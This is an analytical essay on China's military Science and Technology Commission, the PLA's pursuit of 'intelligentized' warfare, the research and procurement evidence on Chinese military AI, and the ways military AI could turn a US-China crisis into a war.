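# China's military Science and Technology Commission and the debate over US-China military AI risk

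## The Commission, intelligentized warfare and the meaning of stability

The Science and Technology Commission (the Commission) is the part of China's high command that looks for new technology with military uses, including artificial intelligence (AI), and promotes its adoption. It answers to the Central Military Commission (CMC), the Communist Party body that commands China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Xi Jinping chairs the CMC. In 2017 the Commission's first director, Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, argued that AI offered China a rare chance to overtake stronger military powers. American analysts took the remark as a sign of Beijing's intentions.

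Three American institutions have done much to shape the debate that followed: the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the Brookings Institution, both think tanks in Washington, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Their analysts have linked China's push for "intelligentized" warfare to fears of an arms race with the United States, of weapons that slip out of human control and of crises that escalate by accident. The PLA uses "intelligentized" to describe war in which AI is as decisive as information technology is today. Many of the analysts also recommend talks between the two governments. The argument has several steps, and evidence for one step does not necessarily support the next.

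### Origins and mission

The Commission grew out of an older committee of scientists. In 1998 the CMC set up a General Armament Department to manage the PLA's weapons, and gave it a Science and Technology Committee under Zhu Guangya, a nuclear physicist. Liu, a microwave specialist who had worked at the Northwest Institute of Nuclear Technology, took over that committee in July 2014. In reforms that began in late 2015, Xi replaced the four "general departments" that had run the PLA, including the General Armament Department, with fifteen smaller bodies directly under the CMC. One of these was the Commission, which began work in January 2016 with Liu at its head.

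China moved the oversight of military science up to the CMC partly to give the leadership more control over the defense industry. The lawyer Kim Kyung-jin recounts a revealing episode in *Science and Technology Commission of the CMC*, a self-published book that draws on American studies and congressional testimony. In January 2011, China's J-20 stealth fighter made its first flight on the day the US defense secretary, Robert Gates, was meeting President Hu Jintao in Beijing. When Gates mentioned the flight, Hu and the civilians beside him appeared to be hearing of it for the first time. Kim takes this as a sign that the defense industry operated separately from the leadership.

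The Commission's official duties are to manage defense science and technology strategy, lead work on frontier technologies, and promote "military-civil fusion", the policy of drawing on civilian firms and universities for military purposes. It has a general office, a bureau for innovation and a bureau for strategy. It ranks one grade below the PLA's five regional theater commands.

Another of the fifteen bodies, the Equipment Development Department, buys weapons. Xi created it in the same reform to centralize weapons development and procurement for all the services. According to Kim, monopoly suppliers under the old system had weakened the PLA's bargaining power and slowed innovation. Suppose a university laboratory finds a way for small drones to keep formation without radio contact. The Commission would be expected to notice the result, judge whether it matters for war and support the work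 needed to take it out of the laboratory. Once the PLA wanted the drones, the Department would turn that need into a program, deal with the manufacturers and see the weapon through to service. In practice the two roles overlap, since the Department also oversees research and both bodies work together on turning new technology into equipment.

A third body with a similar name, the Central Science and Technology Commission, is not part of the CMC. The Party founded it in 2023 to coordinate science policy across the whole Chinese state.

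### The comparison with DARPA

Western writers often describe the Commission as China's version of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). The comparison is partly accurate, since both operate outside ordinary procurement and look for technologies that no military service has asked for yet but that might change how armies fight.

DARPA, though, is mainly an agency for running projects. About a hundred program managers, most of whom stay only a few years, each choose a problem, hire outside teams to work on it and drop what fails. Unlike DARPA, the Commission also does the work of a headquarters staff, writing strategy for the PLA as a whole and coordinating with the civilian economy. In 2017, press reports also compared a different new CMC body, a steering committee on military scientific research, to DARPA.

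For judging the Commission's influence, its most important difference from DARPA is that far less information about it is public. DARPA sends Congress a program-by-program budget request each year, totaling around $4 billion, but nothing comparable exists for the Commission. Kim repeats the DARPA comparison but warns against treating the two as equivalents, and adds that there are still few primary sources on the Commission's budget, personnel and projects. Outsiders therefore cannot work out what share of China's military AI spending passes through it, or whether it has ever stopped a project or forced one on an unwilling service. The comparison can lead readers to fill that gap with what they know about DARPA. Researchers have mostly the Commission's formal mandate and its officers' public statements to study.

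### Mechanized, informatized, intelligentized

Those statements describe warfare as passing through three stages. In mechanized warfare, the advantage comes from having more and better tanks, ships and aircraft. In informatized warfare, it comes from sensors, networks and precision weapons, which let one side see the battlefield and pass targets quickly between units. The 1991 Gulf War, in which American forces routed an Iraqi army equipped for the earlier stage, persuaded Chinese commanders that they were a stage behind. In intelligentized warfare, the advantage is supposed to pass to whoever has the better AI, because both sides already have more data than their staffs can read.

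Mechanized, informatized and intelligentized forces would each hunt a warship differently. A mechanized force sends out aircraft, and their crews attack what they find. An informatized force detects the ship by satellite and sends its position over a data link to a headquarters, where officers choose a missile battery. In an intelligentized force, software would merge the satellite, radar and radio data, rank the likely targets and propose a weapon for each, while unmanned craft changed position without waiting for orders.

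The example contains both decision-support systems and autonomous weapons, which the debate often conflates. A decision-support system is software that sorts information or proposes options while a human makes the decision, whereas an autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. An army could make much progress toward intelligentization with decision-support systems alone. Kim makes the related point that the Chinese idea is hard to reduce to individual weapons fitted with AI, because it concerns how a force as a whole observes, decides and strikes.

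The PLA has its own reason to want AI that helps commanders make decisions. It has fought no major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, and its internal critics say some officers suffer from the "five incapables": they cannot judge a situation, understand the intentions of higher command, make operational decisions, deploy forces or handle the unexpected. Kim links this criticism to the PLA's interest in AI that would shorten the cycle of observation, decision and attack. The same weakness could make the technology riskier, because an officer who cannot judge a situation would also struggle to evaluate an AI system's assessment of it.

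The stages overlap. Many PLA units were still completing the first two when Xi called for faster military intelligentization at the October 2017 Party congress. China's 2019 defense white paper described intelligentized warfare as being on the horizon. The leadership has also set dates for the military as a whole: 2027, the PLA's centenary; 2035, for basically completing its modernization; and 2049, for a "world-class" force.

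### Liu Guozhi's argument

In March 2017, as a delegate at the annual session of China's legislature, Liu argued that AI would change how forces organize, equip themselves and fight, and might bring about a revolution in military affairs. He said China should use the moment to "overtake on the curve", and warned that those who failed to disrupt others would be disrupted themselves.

The phrase comes from motor racing, where a bend gives the trailing car a chance to pass a faster one, and it is common in Chinese discussions of industry. In the military version of the argument, American superiority rests on things that took decades to build, such as carrier groups, stealth aircraft, satellites and combat experience, and China cannot catch up soon by building the same things. But when the basis of military power changes, much of what the US has built loses value and the competitors start closer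 to level. If AI is such a change, a latecomer that moves early can pass the leader, and one that hesitates may fall behind for another generation. Kim finds the same reasoning in Chinese strategy generally, which accepts that the US is ahead and treats emerging technology as a way to neutralize its lead.

The weak premise is that the countries start level. New technology can also widen a lead if the country in front has more money, better chips and more experience in turning software into working weapons. Liu seems to admit this in warning about disruption, since China could be the country that suffers it.

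The remarks reached English readers mainly through Elsa Kania, an American analyst of the PLA. She translated parts of them in a June 2017 essay and drew on Liu again that November in *Battlefield Singularity*, a CNAS report that became a standard early source on Chinese military AI. The remarks were appealing as evidence because Liu was a serving general, ran the body responsible for new military technology, and had said openly that he wanted to overtake. With so few documents in the field, a statement like that gets quoted widely, and later writers could use it as shorthand for the Chinese state's intentions.

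Liu's remarks support some of the conclusions drawn from them. Xi's instruction to the Party congress seven months later shows that Liu was not alone in his enthusiasm. But Liu headed an agency for new technology and was explaining at a political meeting why new technology deserved priority, as officials in that position usually do. He was also reacting to the United States. From 2014 the Pentagon had been promoting its "Third Offset" strategy, which put autonomy and AI at the center of plans to stay ahead of China and Russia, and PLA writers followed it closely. Quoted without that background, Liu appears to be starting a race that he thought had already begun.

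### The missing directors

In August 2026 the Chinese business magazine Caixin reported that the two men known to have led the Commission had both disappeared from the membership lists of China's national academies, where membership is normally for life. Caixin's *中国工程院撤下军委科技委原主任、海军中将赵晓哲院士简历* (2026) identifies them as Liu, formerly of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and his successor, Vice Admiral Zhao Xiaozhe, whose name and biography the Chinese Academy of Engineering had just removed from its website. Zhao, 63, is an expert in command-and-control information systems, the field that produces military decision-support software. Caixin Global's *Ex-Directors of China's Military Tech Commission Lose Elite Academic Titles* (2026) reports that the academies had made no official announcement. Caixin gave no reason for either removal.

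On October 29 the Party's Central Committee approved the CMC's investigation reports on Zhao and fifteen other officers for "serious violations of discipline and law" and confirmed their expulsion from the Party. The phrase usually signals corruption but can also cover political offenses. The meeting's official communiqué, published by Xinhua as *受权发布|中国共产党第二十届中央委员会第五次全体会议公报* (2026), gives no details of what any of the officers did and doesn't connect Zhao's case with AI. Zhao's case was part of a wider purge that by late August had left the CMC with two active members out of seven, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026).

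Liu is not among the sixteen, but that does not clear him. Meetings of this kind confirm the expulsion of current Central Committee members, and Liu sat on the previous committee, so his name would not be expected there. Why he lost his academy title remains unexplained.

It is also unclear who runs the Commission now. Caixin calls Zhao its former director and names no successor. *中共军委科技委前主任赵晓哲被工程院除名* (2026), an article in The Epoch Times, a newspaper hostile to the Party, dates Zhao's promotion to director to 2021. It also reports that a deputy director, Xu Weijin, attended in his place when the Politburo, the Party's top leadership, held a study session on AI in April 2025. Xu's attendance at one meeting does not establish that he is now the director. For the argument about Chinese intentions, the turnover matters mainly because Liu left the post in 2021, so his 2017 speech is weak evidence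 of what the Commission wants under a leader whom outsiders cannot name.

### Three kinds of stability

People who worry about military AI use terms that strategists developed for nuclear weapons during the Cold War. One of these terms, "strategic stability", means that rivals have little incentive to use force, above all nuclear weapons, against each other. For example, if two countries each keep missile submarines at sea that the other cannot find, neither can expect to escape retaliation, so neither gains by attacking.

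Crisis stability is the part of strategic stability that concerns the incentive to strike first in a crisis. If two air forces both keep their bombers in the open on a few runways, whichever attacks first destroys the other on the ground. Even if both prefer peace, each has to ask whether the other is about to attack, and knows that the other is asking the same thing.

Let W be the value a government puts on a crisis ending without war, F the value of a war in which it strikes first, S the value of a war in which the enemy does, and p its estimate of the probability that the enemy will attack if the government waits. Striking first looks better when F is greater than pS + (1 − p)W, that is, when p exceeds (W − F)/(W − S). If W is 0, F is −60 and S is −100, the government attacks only if it thinks an enemy attack is more than 60 percent likely. If a new sensor then makes a first strike more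 effective and raises F to −40, the threshold drops to 40 percent, so a weaker suspicion is enough to start a war even though the government is no more aggressive than before.

Arms race stability concerns the incentive to build up forces in response to a rival. If one country builds missile defenses, the other may build more missiles to get through them, which gives the first a reason to build more defenses. Kim describes a similar loop between China and the United States, in which Chinese planners expect the United States, as a declining power, to try to hold China down, so they arm, Washington responds, and the response confirms their expectation.

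The two parts can conflict. A country that builds more missiles and puts them on trucks makes its force harder to destroy, which gives both sides less reason to strike first in a crisis. But its rival may respond to the added missiles by building more of its own.

### The argument as a chain

The argument that the Commission's work makes US-China talks necessary consists of four claims. The first is that the Commission has pushed the PLA toward intelligentized warfare. The second is that the United States responds with its own military AI, China responds in turn, and the two are in a race. The third is that the race puts fast or poorly tested systems into forces that face each other near Taiwan and in the South China Sea, where they raise the incentive to strike first or the chance of an unintended attack. The fourth is that the two governments therefore need to talk.

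Each claim could be false even if the one before it is true. A push from headquarters may produce speeches and prototypes but few weapons in service. Two countries may both buy AI because it is useful, with little regard for what the other buys. Better sensors and analysis might calm a crisis by showing that the other side is not preparing to attack.

The case for talks could hold even if the United States and China are not in a race, because a collision between two unmanned vessels would be dangerous either way. But it also depends on some reason to believe that talks would change what either military does.

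## What Chinese military writings and purchases show

Outsiders cannot inspect the PLA's AI programs, so they study what Chinese officers and engineers publish and what the PLA asks companies to sell it. Publications are better evidence of ambitions and worries than of what units have in service. Purchase notices are closer to practice, but they do not show whether the PLA received a product that works.

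### The claim that China wants to overtake

Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) is a major source of the idea that China is racing to pass the United States in military AI. Kania drew on Chinese press reports, government plans, academic articles and technical papers. Since the 1990s, the PLA had concentrated on weapons that exploit weak points in American battle networks. Kania argued that with AI it was changing its approach and trying to overtake the United States through innovation, not just catch up. She also thought the PLA might be less reluctant than the American military to take humans out of decisions. Her title refers to a point that some Chinese writers expected, when combat becomes too fast for humans to follow.

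Kania warned in 2017 that the competition could produce "destabilizing arms race dynamics" and urged Washington to look for ways to reduce the risk. She also wrote that China still lagged in cutting-edge research and was short of skilled people. The PLA appeared to have no formal AI strategy, and its technical and command officers probably held different views. China had ambitions to overtake the United States, but Chinese writers also feared that the American lead would grow into a "generational gap".

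This kind of close reading suits a new subject, and Kania presented her work as a baseline for later research. But she did not draw a fixed sample, so readers cannot tell how common the bold statements were in PLA publications at the time.

### What Chinese experts write for one another

Later researchers chose their texts more systematically. For *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities*, CSET examined 58 journal articles from 2016 to 2020 by PLA officers, defense engineers and university academics, and used one framework to analyze their arguments about military capability and strategic stability. CSET wanted to study the views of people who work on the technology rather than rely on leaders' speeches, which critics can dismiss as empty rhetoric.

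These experts tended to overestimate American military AI. Some relied on outdated or inaccurate projections of US spending and forces. CSET compares their fears to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when many Americans believed the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in long-range missiles, although the United States was ahead. The Chinese writers expected AI to weaken strategic stability, and worried that American systems would overwhelm China's air defenses or leave it too little time to respond to an attack. They frequently cited the perceived US lead as a reason for China to invest more. Each side could overestimate the other and arm in response, starting a race even if neither wanted to lead.

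Experts who write for colleagues have less reason to boast than a general at a political meeting, but they may have reason to exaggerate American strength, since a frightening rival helps justify research funding. Neither the 58 articles nor the framework can show whether the writers believed everything they wrote or whether commanders listened to them.

For *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), CSET researcher Sam Bresnick searched China's main database of academic journals and read 130 articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022. He then concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles, to learn what Chinese experts thought was going wrong. PLA affiliates had written 20 of these, defense industry employees 16, and academics at civilian universities 12. The rest came from a ministry, companies without clear military links, or writers whose employer he could not identify.

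Many of the writers thought the PLA was behind the US military. They doubted it could protect its networks from attack or keep communications working in a major war, and they complained of poor military data, inadequate sensors and weak testing. They also feared that untrustworthy AI might start or escalate a war, kill civilians or fire on friendly troops. These fears are evidence against the common American assumption that Chinese strategists have few qualms about the technology.

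Bresnick picked the 59 articles because they discussed problems, so they cannot show how pessimistic Chinese experts are overall. He also counted recommendations as evidence of shortcomings, because openly criticizing the PLA can damage a career. That is reasonable, but it can mean treating an ordinary call for better sensors as an admission of weakness. Bresnick does not claim that the authors influence policy, and he notes that censorship may have removed some views.

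RAND, an American research organization, published the most recent review, *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026). It covers more than 100 articles from January 2024 to July 2025, drawn from 16 journals in which PLA researchers often publish and from military news media such as the *PLA Daily*, the CMC's official newspaper. Most of the research concerned the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. Engineers wrote about recognizing ships and aircraft, guiding missiles and keeping swarms of drones in formation.

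A smaller body of work dealt with logistics, where the PLA seems closer to everyday use of AI. Army, navy and air force units all reported using it to manage warehouses. Wang and colleagues found conceptual discussion of faster decision-making and of machines that cooperate in combat in PLA publications, but no concrete applications. They do cite a January 2026 state television report on tests of swarm software at the National University of Defense Technology, where one operator could control more than 200 drones. Such tests show technical progress but provide little evidence of how a swarm would perform against jamming and air defenses.

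The ambition Kania described persisted in 2025, when a professor at the same university wrote of opening a new generational gap with the armed forces of developed countries, this time in China's favor. Other authors in the RAND sample complained that the PLA lacked real-world data and that its officers did not understand AI well enough.

Wang and colleagues found very little about escalation, which had worried the writers surveyed in both CSET studies. They cannot tell whether PLA researchers lack interest in the subject, discuss it in restricted journals or leave it to civilians. The choice of journals probably explains part of the difference. Most of the 16 journals are engineering titles, such as *Tactical Missile Technology* and *Control Theory and Applications*, whereas Bresnick's sample included papers on strategic stability and the ethics of military AI. The RAND researchers could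 read only the abstracts of some articles, and all the articles were too recent for citations to show which ones mattered.

### What the PLA asks companies to sell

Procurement records can show whether any of this interest turns into spending. CSET found 343 AI-related equipment contracts in a sample of more than 66,000 procurement records from 2020. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) uses more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024, which are public notices inviting companies to bid for work. Comparing the two totals does not measure growth, because the first counts contracts and the second counts requests.

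The CSET researchers used keywords and a language model to find the relevant notices. This method came from a companion study of the PLA's use of civilian suppliers, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025). The model also translated the notices. The researchers then read a large subset and checked translations against the Chinese.

The requests covered almost every part of military work. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for sonar software to identify submarines, algorithms to determine a satellite's orbit, forecasts of political events, and a searchable library of material for making fake videos. Some specified American-designed chips, or models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Many had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests that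 the PLA was experimenting and expected some projects to fail.

Much of the effort went into finding American ships and submarines and countering American satellites. This looks like the older Chinese approach of targeting American vulnerabilities. Kania thought that approach might be giving way to a broader contest in innovation, but the PLA may be pursuing both.

The figure of 9,000 is easy to misread because the researchers' definition of "AI-related" includes virtual reality equipment, data storage and autonomous vehicles as well as AI models. In some notices, they could not tell whether the product would use AI at all. The collection excludes classified purchases and contains no major weapons systems. The notices have since gone offline, and they withheld references to individual documents because of their sensitivity, so others cannot easily check the researchers' interpretation. Most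 importantly, a request does not show whether a supplier delivered the product or a unit adopted it, and Probasco and colleagues say they did not measure adoption.

The same three researchers, Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul, made bolder claims a month later in the *Foreign Affairs* article *China's AI Arsenal* (2026). They argue that China is "urgently" pursuing intelligentization and that their analysis shows the PLA "is delivering". In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (2026), Jaehwan Lim, a political scientist at Aoyama Gakuin University in Japan, finds their evidence compelling and takes their article to mean that China is further along than most observers assume. The evidence is compelling on the breadth and speed of Chinese experiments, but the CSET report offers much less evidence of systems in regular use.

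Bresnick had emphasized China's difficulties in an earlier *Foreign Affairs* article, *The Obstacles to China's AI Power* (2024). The change in emphasis may be due as much to the type of document studied as to events in China, since engineers writing in journals explain what does not work yet, while procurement offices describe what they would like to have.

### Can software make up for weak officers?

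The writings and the purchases seem to differ most on command. According to *China's AI Arsenal*, China's leaders distrust the PLA's chain of command and may be tempted to use decision-support systems in place of weak, inexperienced officers. Lim read the *PLA Daily* to see whether the military accepts that idea.

He collected more than 145,000 articles from January 2018 to June 2026 and used keywords to select about 57,000 that dealt with AI, command or Party control. He then searched for phrases that gave the final decision, or responsibility for it, to a human commander. The number of military AI articles with such phrases rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. The newspaper's writers present AI as an assistant that can process information and offer options, and argue that only a human can bear responsibility for war. *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy*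 (2025), published by the American think tank FPRI, draws on a separate reading of the newspaper and reports similar doubts there about autonomous decision-making in fast-changing combat.

By Lim's count, articles asserting the commander's final authority rose from 45 to 153. Over the same years the paper's AI coverage grew from 967 articles to 2,513, so the share making that assertion rose only from about 4.7 percent to 6.1 percent. Articles linking AI to command roughly tripled, nearly as fast as those asserting the commander's authority. The increase therefore does not mean that the PLA became much more cautious.

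Keyword counts also miss irony, emphasis and context. Nothing appears in the *PLA Daily* without official approval, so the counts show the position the institution endorses, which may differ from what officers privately think. Lim accounts for this by inferring only that, if Xi wants AI to substitute for commanders, he is imposing the idea on a military that publicly rejects it.

The writings and the purchases conflict less than they seem to. Decision-support systems leave the decision to a human, so the PLA can buy thousands of them without contradicting what its newspaper says. But the human's role could become a formality if an inexperienced officer has only seconds to decide.

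The evidence for substitution is not very direct either. The requests describe what the software should do, and none of those that Probasco and colleagues quote gives weak officers as the reason for buying it. The researchers infer that motive from what others have written about the officer corps. Wang and colleagues treat the use of advanced AI to compensate for commanders' shortcomings as a possibility to watch. Substitution is a plausible reason for the PLA to want these systems, given its own complaints about officers who cannot judge a situation, but so far nobody has documented a case.

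### The purges and the data

The shortage of experienced commanders worsened in January 2026, when China's defense ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the CMC, and Liu Zhenli, its chief of joint staff. Lim describes them as the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. Their removal left only Xi and Zhang Shengmin, who has spent his career enforcing discipline, on the CMC. When the Party promoted Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo in late October, he was still the CMC's only member besides Xi, according to ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026).

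The losses go well below the CMC. Lin, Hart and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, built a database of generals and lieutenant generals from official announcements and from absences at meetings the officers should have attended. Their report, *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think* (2026), counts 36 confirmed purges since 2022 and 65 possible ones. Absence is an uncertain sign of a purge, since an officer may be ill or awaiting a new job. In February 2026 only 11 of 52 key posts had a permanent occupant, and acting officers held another 23. CNA's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026) reports that by August Xi had put newly promoted full generals in charge of key commands, though many other senior posts still appeared to have acting or unconfirmed holders.

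Lim argues that the purges could corrupt the data that military AI uses. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear have a strong incentive to report what the leadership wants to hear. If a unit exaggerates its readiness, and a decision-support system uses that report to judge whether an operation can succeed, the system's output will reflect the same exaggeration but appear objective. The problem mainly affects software that depends on human reporting, such as readiness assessments, logistics records and personnel files. Leaders might want this same software as a substitute for officers they distrust. A program that identifies submarines from sonar recordings is much less exposed.

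Official documents offer some support for this. Disciplinary rules that the CMC issued at the end of 2025 warn against false war-preparedness and fabricated training results. The *PLA Daily* also covers bad data at length. Lim found about 340 articles that link AI to subjects such as training data and data quality, and the term "data fabrication" appeared 24 times in the first half of 2026, compared with six in all of 2025. But he found no article that connects pressure to misreport inside the military with the data its AI would use. Writers may not see the connection, or may be unable to publish it because it would implicate Xi's own campaign.

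No one has yet shown that a Chinese military system gave bad advice because of a false readiness report. Officers in many armies exaggerate readiness, and Lim does not measure whether Chinese officers do so more than they did before the purges. The timing also weakens his suggestion that Xi is betting on AI to repair the damage. Xi called for faster intelligentization in 2017, and the CSET procurement requests date from 2023 and 2024, before the CMC lost most of its members. The purges may have made AI more attractive to him, but they cannot explain why the program began.

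### Is there a race, and who is ahead?

The two countries are in an arms race only if each is buying AI in response to the other. Chinese writers watch the United States closely, and the experts in CSET's first study cited American progress to argue for Chinese investment. In the RAND sample, researchers at the National University of Defense Technology warned that AI-enabled weapons might start an arms race, and blamed an unnamed "hegemonic country". On the American side, Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul cite China's requests as a reason for the Pentagon to develop and buy AI faster. They also find that some of these requests closely resemble American programs, including one to acquire thousands of cheap drones and another to connect commanders and weapons across the services.

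Similar purchases do not by themselves show that China is reacting to the United States. Militaries with access to the same commercial technology will tend to buy similar things, and any navy would like to find submarines more easily. The PLA also has its own reasons to want AI, including a possible war over Taiwan and doubts about its officers. None of these studies traces a Chinese purchase to a particular American one, or shows that China would have bought less if the United States had held back. CSET's first study advised Washington to avoid arms racing but acknowledged it was unclear whether Beijing would respond to restraint.

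The Chinese texts mostly put the United States ahead in military AI. Bresnick and his coauthors agree that it retains advantages in computing power, technical talent and operational experience, and add that the PLA lacks many of the datasets needed for military AI. They also note that having the best commercial models does not guarantee that an army will be the first to use AI. China has other strengths, including the mass production of cheap drones. *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, a chapter from the National Bureau of Asian Research, an American think tank, concludes that outsiders lack the reliable information needed to measure how far Chinese forces have adopted AI.

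Chinese writings that describe the country as catching up are consistent with the view that it wants to overtake the United States, but they are evidence against the stronger claim that it is already pulling ahead. The evidence best supports the view that China's military thinks it is behind, hopes AI will let it jump ahead, and is trying many applications quickly. It is unknown how many of these applications work.

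### The Commission's place in the evidence

Very little of this research concerns the Commission. Kania introduces a chapter with a quotation from Liu. Bresnick quotes Liu's remark about overtaking, then gives the Commission one sentence, on its move to direct CMC control. RAND's paper, Lim's article and the CSET procurement report do not discuss it. The CSET report does not break the procurement requests down by issuing office, so it cannot show whether the Commission started, funded or knew about a given project. Small experimental purchases with short deadlines fit the Commission's mandate, but the services and military research institutes also have reasons to buy experimental technology.

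## How military AI could turn a crisis into a war

Even if both militaries put AI into the forces that face each other near Taiwan, that alone would not show that AI makes war more likely. CNAS's *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023) describes five "pathways" by which military AI could lead to "strategic risks", meaning a higher risk of armed conflict or the threat of nuclear war. Jacob Stokes, a co-author, went through them again for a congressional commission in *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition* (2024). He calls the list provisional because nobody yet knows all the uses of the technology.

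### Five pathways

CNAS begins with the military balance, which Stokes thinks is perhaps the most likely source of trouble. AI could help the PLA repair equipment before it fails, move supplies and train crews, giving China more military power for the same money. Uncrewed aircraft flying beside crewed fighters might also strengthen it in combat. If enough small gains shifted the balance in China's favor, the risk of conflict could rise. This assumes that the present balance is what deters Beijing, that the United States does not improve as fast, and that Chinese leaders notice the change. Stokes concedes that the effect is hard to measure and that AI would be only one cause of it. In this scenario, China would choose to fight, so war would not depend on an accident.

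AI could also turn a crisis into a war by shortening the time leaders have for a high-stakes choice, giving them bad information, or tempting a rival to disrupt their deliberations with a large propaganda campaign. A government that expects its enemy to plan an attack in minutes may feel it has to respond as quickly. But faster analysis could also give leaders more time to think, so the argument depends on them using the time saved to decide sooner and believing the software's output.

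Uncrewed systems could escalate a crisis because leaders may send a drone where they would not risk a pilot, the other side may see the drone's behavior as a provocation, or the drone may malfunction. For any of these to lead to war, the other government has to react much as it would to a crewed ship or aircraft, and governments have often reacted more mildly. China seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea in December 2016 and returned it within a week. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that the likely deaths were out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. But leaders may risk more drone incidents if they expect the consequences to be minor, and a drone sinking a crewed warship would be much more serious.

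Surveillance is the fourth item on CNAS's list. AI is good at finding patterns in huge amounts of sensor data, and it could make new kinds of collection practical in places with few agreed rules, with surveillance balloons as Stokes's example. The collection can cause a crisis, as a Chinese balloon did when it crossed the United States in early 2023. Better surveillance can also make forces easier to destroy, which gives an advantage to whoever shoots first, but only if the attacker can hit a target before it moves and decoys do not fool the software.

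The last pathway concerns command, control and communications. The PLA is developing a concept called "multidomain precision warfare", in which it would attack the links American forces depend on, such as satellite communications and supply systems, without having to fight ship against ship. The United States is building a comparable network of its own. AI could strengthen both these networks and attacks on them. A commander who expects to lose contact with his missiles early in a war has a reason to fire them while he can, which Stokes calls "use or lose" pressure.

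In the earlier example of the first-strike formula, striking first was worth −60 and being attacked −100, so striking first was the better choice once the chance of being attacked passed 60 percent. If the enemy's first strike would also cut the government's communications, so that being attacked is worth −150, that threshold drops to 60/150, or 40 percent. Forces that can fight for days without their headquarters would be under much less pressure to strike first, so the argument depends on backups being poor.

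### Nuclear forces and nuclear command

AI could combine data from many sensors to track mobile nuclear missile launchers on land and perhaps submarines at sea, whose safety depends on being hard to find. A country that feared losing its missiles in a first strike might launch them early in a crisis. Stokes describes these applications of AI as theoretical but possibly feasible in the medium term. China has more to fear from such tracking because it has far fewer warheads than the United States, and Stokes suggests that this could be one of several reasons it is building more. A larger arsenal would reduce the pressure to launch early in a crisis, but it would also encourage an arms race.

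Software inside nuclear command is another risk, though handing the launch decision to a machine looks unlikely. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) notes that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including China and the United States, have said in some form that humans will stay in control of nuclear use. Biden and Xi jointly affirmed the principle of human control in 2024. In 2020, Elsa Kania thought it "all but certain" that Xi Jinping would remain in the loop.

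But these promises cover only the final order. Software could still determine which warnings reach a leader and which options appear first. A president could therefore personally order a launch because of a false warning without breaking the promise.

A government might even choose automation to make its threats more believable. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London writes that experiments by Michael Horowitz and others suggest nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because humans have less control over them. That lack of control would also make it harder to call off a mistaken attack.

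### Rushing weapons into service

CNAS's pathways mostly concern what AI can do once armies have it, whereas Kania worried about how they would acquire it. *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation* (Kania, 2020), a Brookings paper, argued that the PLA could rush to deploy weapons that are unsafe, untested or unreliable in real conditions, because its leaders want to catch up with and surpass the United States and safety testing takes time. Complex systems tend to fail more often, particularly when an enemy is interfering with them. The PLA had published no policy on how it tests such weapons, and without recent combat experience it might expect too much of them.

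Kania's evidence supports only the possibility of military AI turning a crisis into a war. She found the PLA fairly pragmatic about the reliability of new technology, and she found no direct proof that it had fielded a weapon that met the PLA's own definition of an "AI weapon". She also found no clear evidence that the PLA was keener than other militaries to remove humans from decisions, although in 2017 she had thought it might be.

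Her argument also applies to countries other than China. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, makes a similar case about militaries in general, though he denies that an AI arms race exists. The definition he uses requires military spending to grow abnormally fast, by more than 10 percent a year. One estimate put American military AI research at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7 percent of the defense budget. But officials who believe they are in a race may still cut testing to get a system into service first.

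His best example is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. It crashed four times during development, killing 30 service members. Under schedule pressure, the program had run only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition that later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The program's manager blamed a funding deadline, so the case is weak evidence about the effects of foreign competition, but it shows that even a military with long experience and public auditors can skip tests when it is in a hurry.

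Top American national security officials have since argued that deterrence depends on adopting AI with "unprecedented speed and risk tolerance", according to GovCIO Media's *U.S. Faces New Era of AI-Driven Conflict with China*. Such statements would worry a Chinese planner, just as Liu Guozhi's remarks about overtaking worried Americans, though they don't prove that anyone has skipped a test.

### How much a human decides

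Writers on autonomous weapons distinguish between a human "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop". The most important difference is what happens if the human does nothing. With a human in the loop, someone has to approve each attack, so the weapon does not fire if the operator hesitates or the radio fails. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks unless a supervisor stops it, so the attack goes ahead if the supervisor hesitates or the radio fails. With the human out of the loop, people can limit the weapon only before launch, for example by setting an area, a time limit and a list of permitted targets.

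Faster weapons put pressure on militaries to reduce human supervision. If a missile will hit a ship in 20 seconds and an officer needs 30 to approve a response, waiting for approval means losing the ship. Some defenses against incoming missiles and rockets already work automatically for this reason. Scharre fears that automation will spread well beyond them, because each side's faster weapons leave the other less time to respond. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, asked how America should respond if an enemy's machines "make decisions faster, even if they're bad". Scharre compares the danger to stock markets, where very fast automated trading has contributed to sudden crashes. No outside authority can pause a war the way an exchange can halt trading when prices move too quickly.

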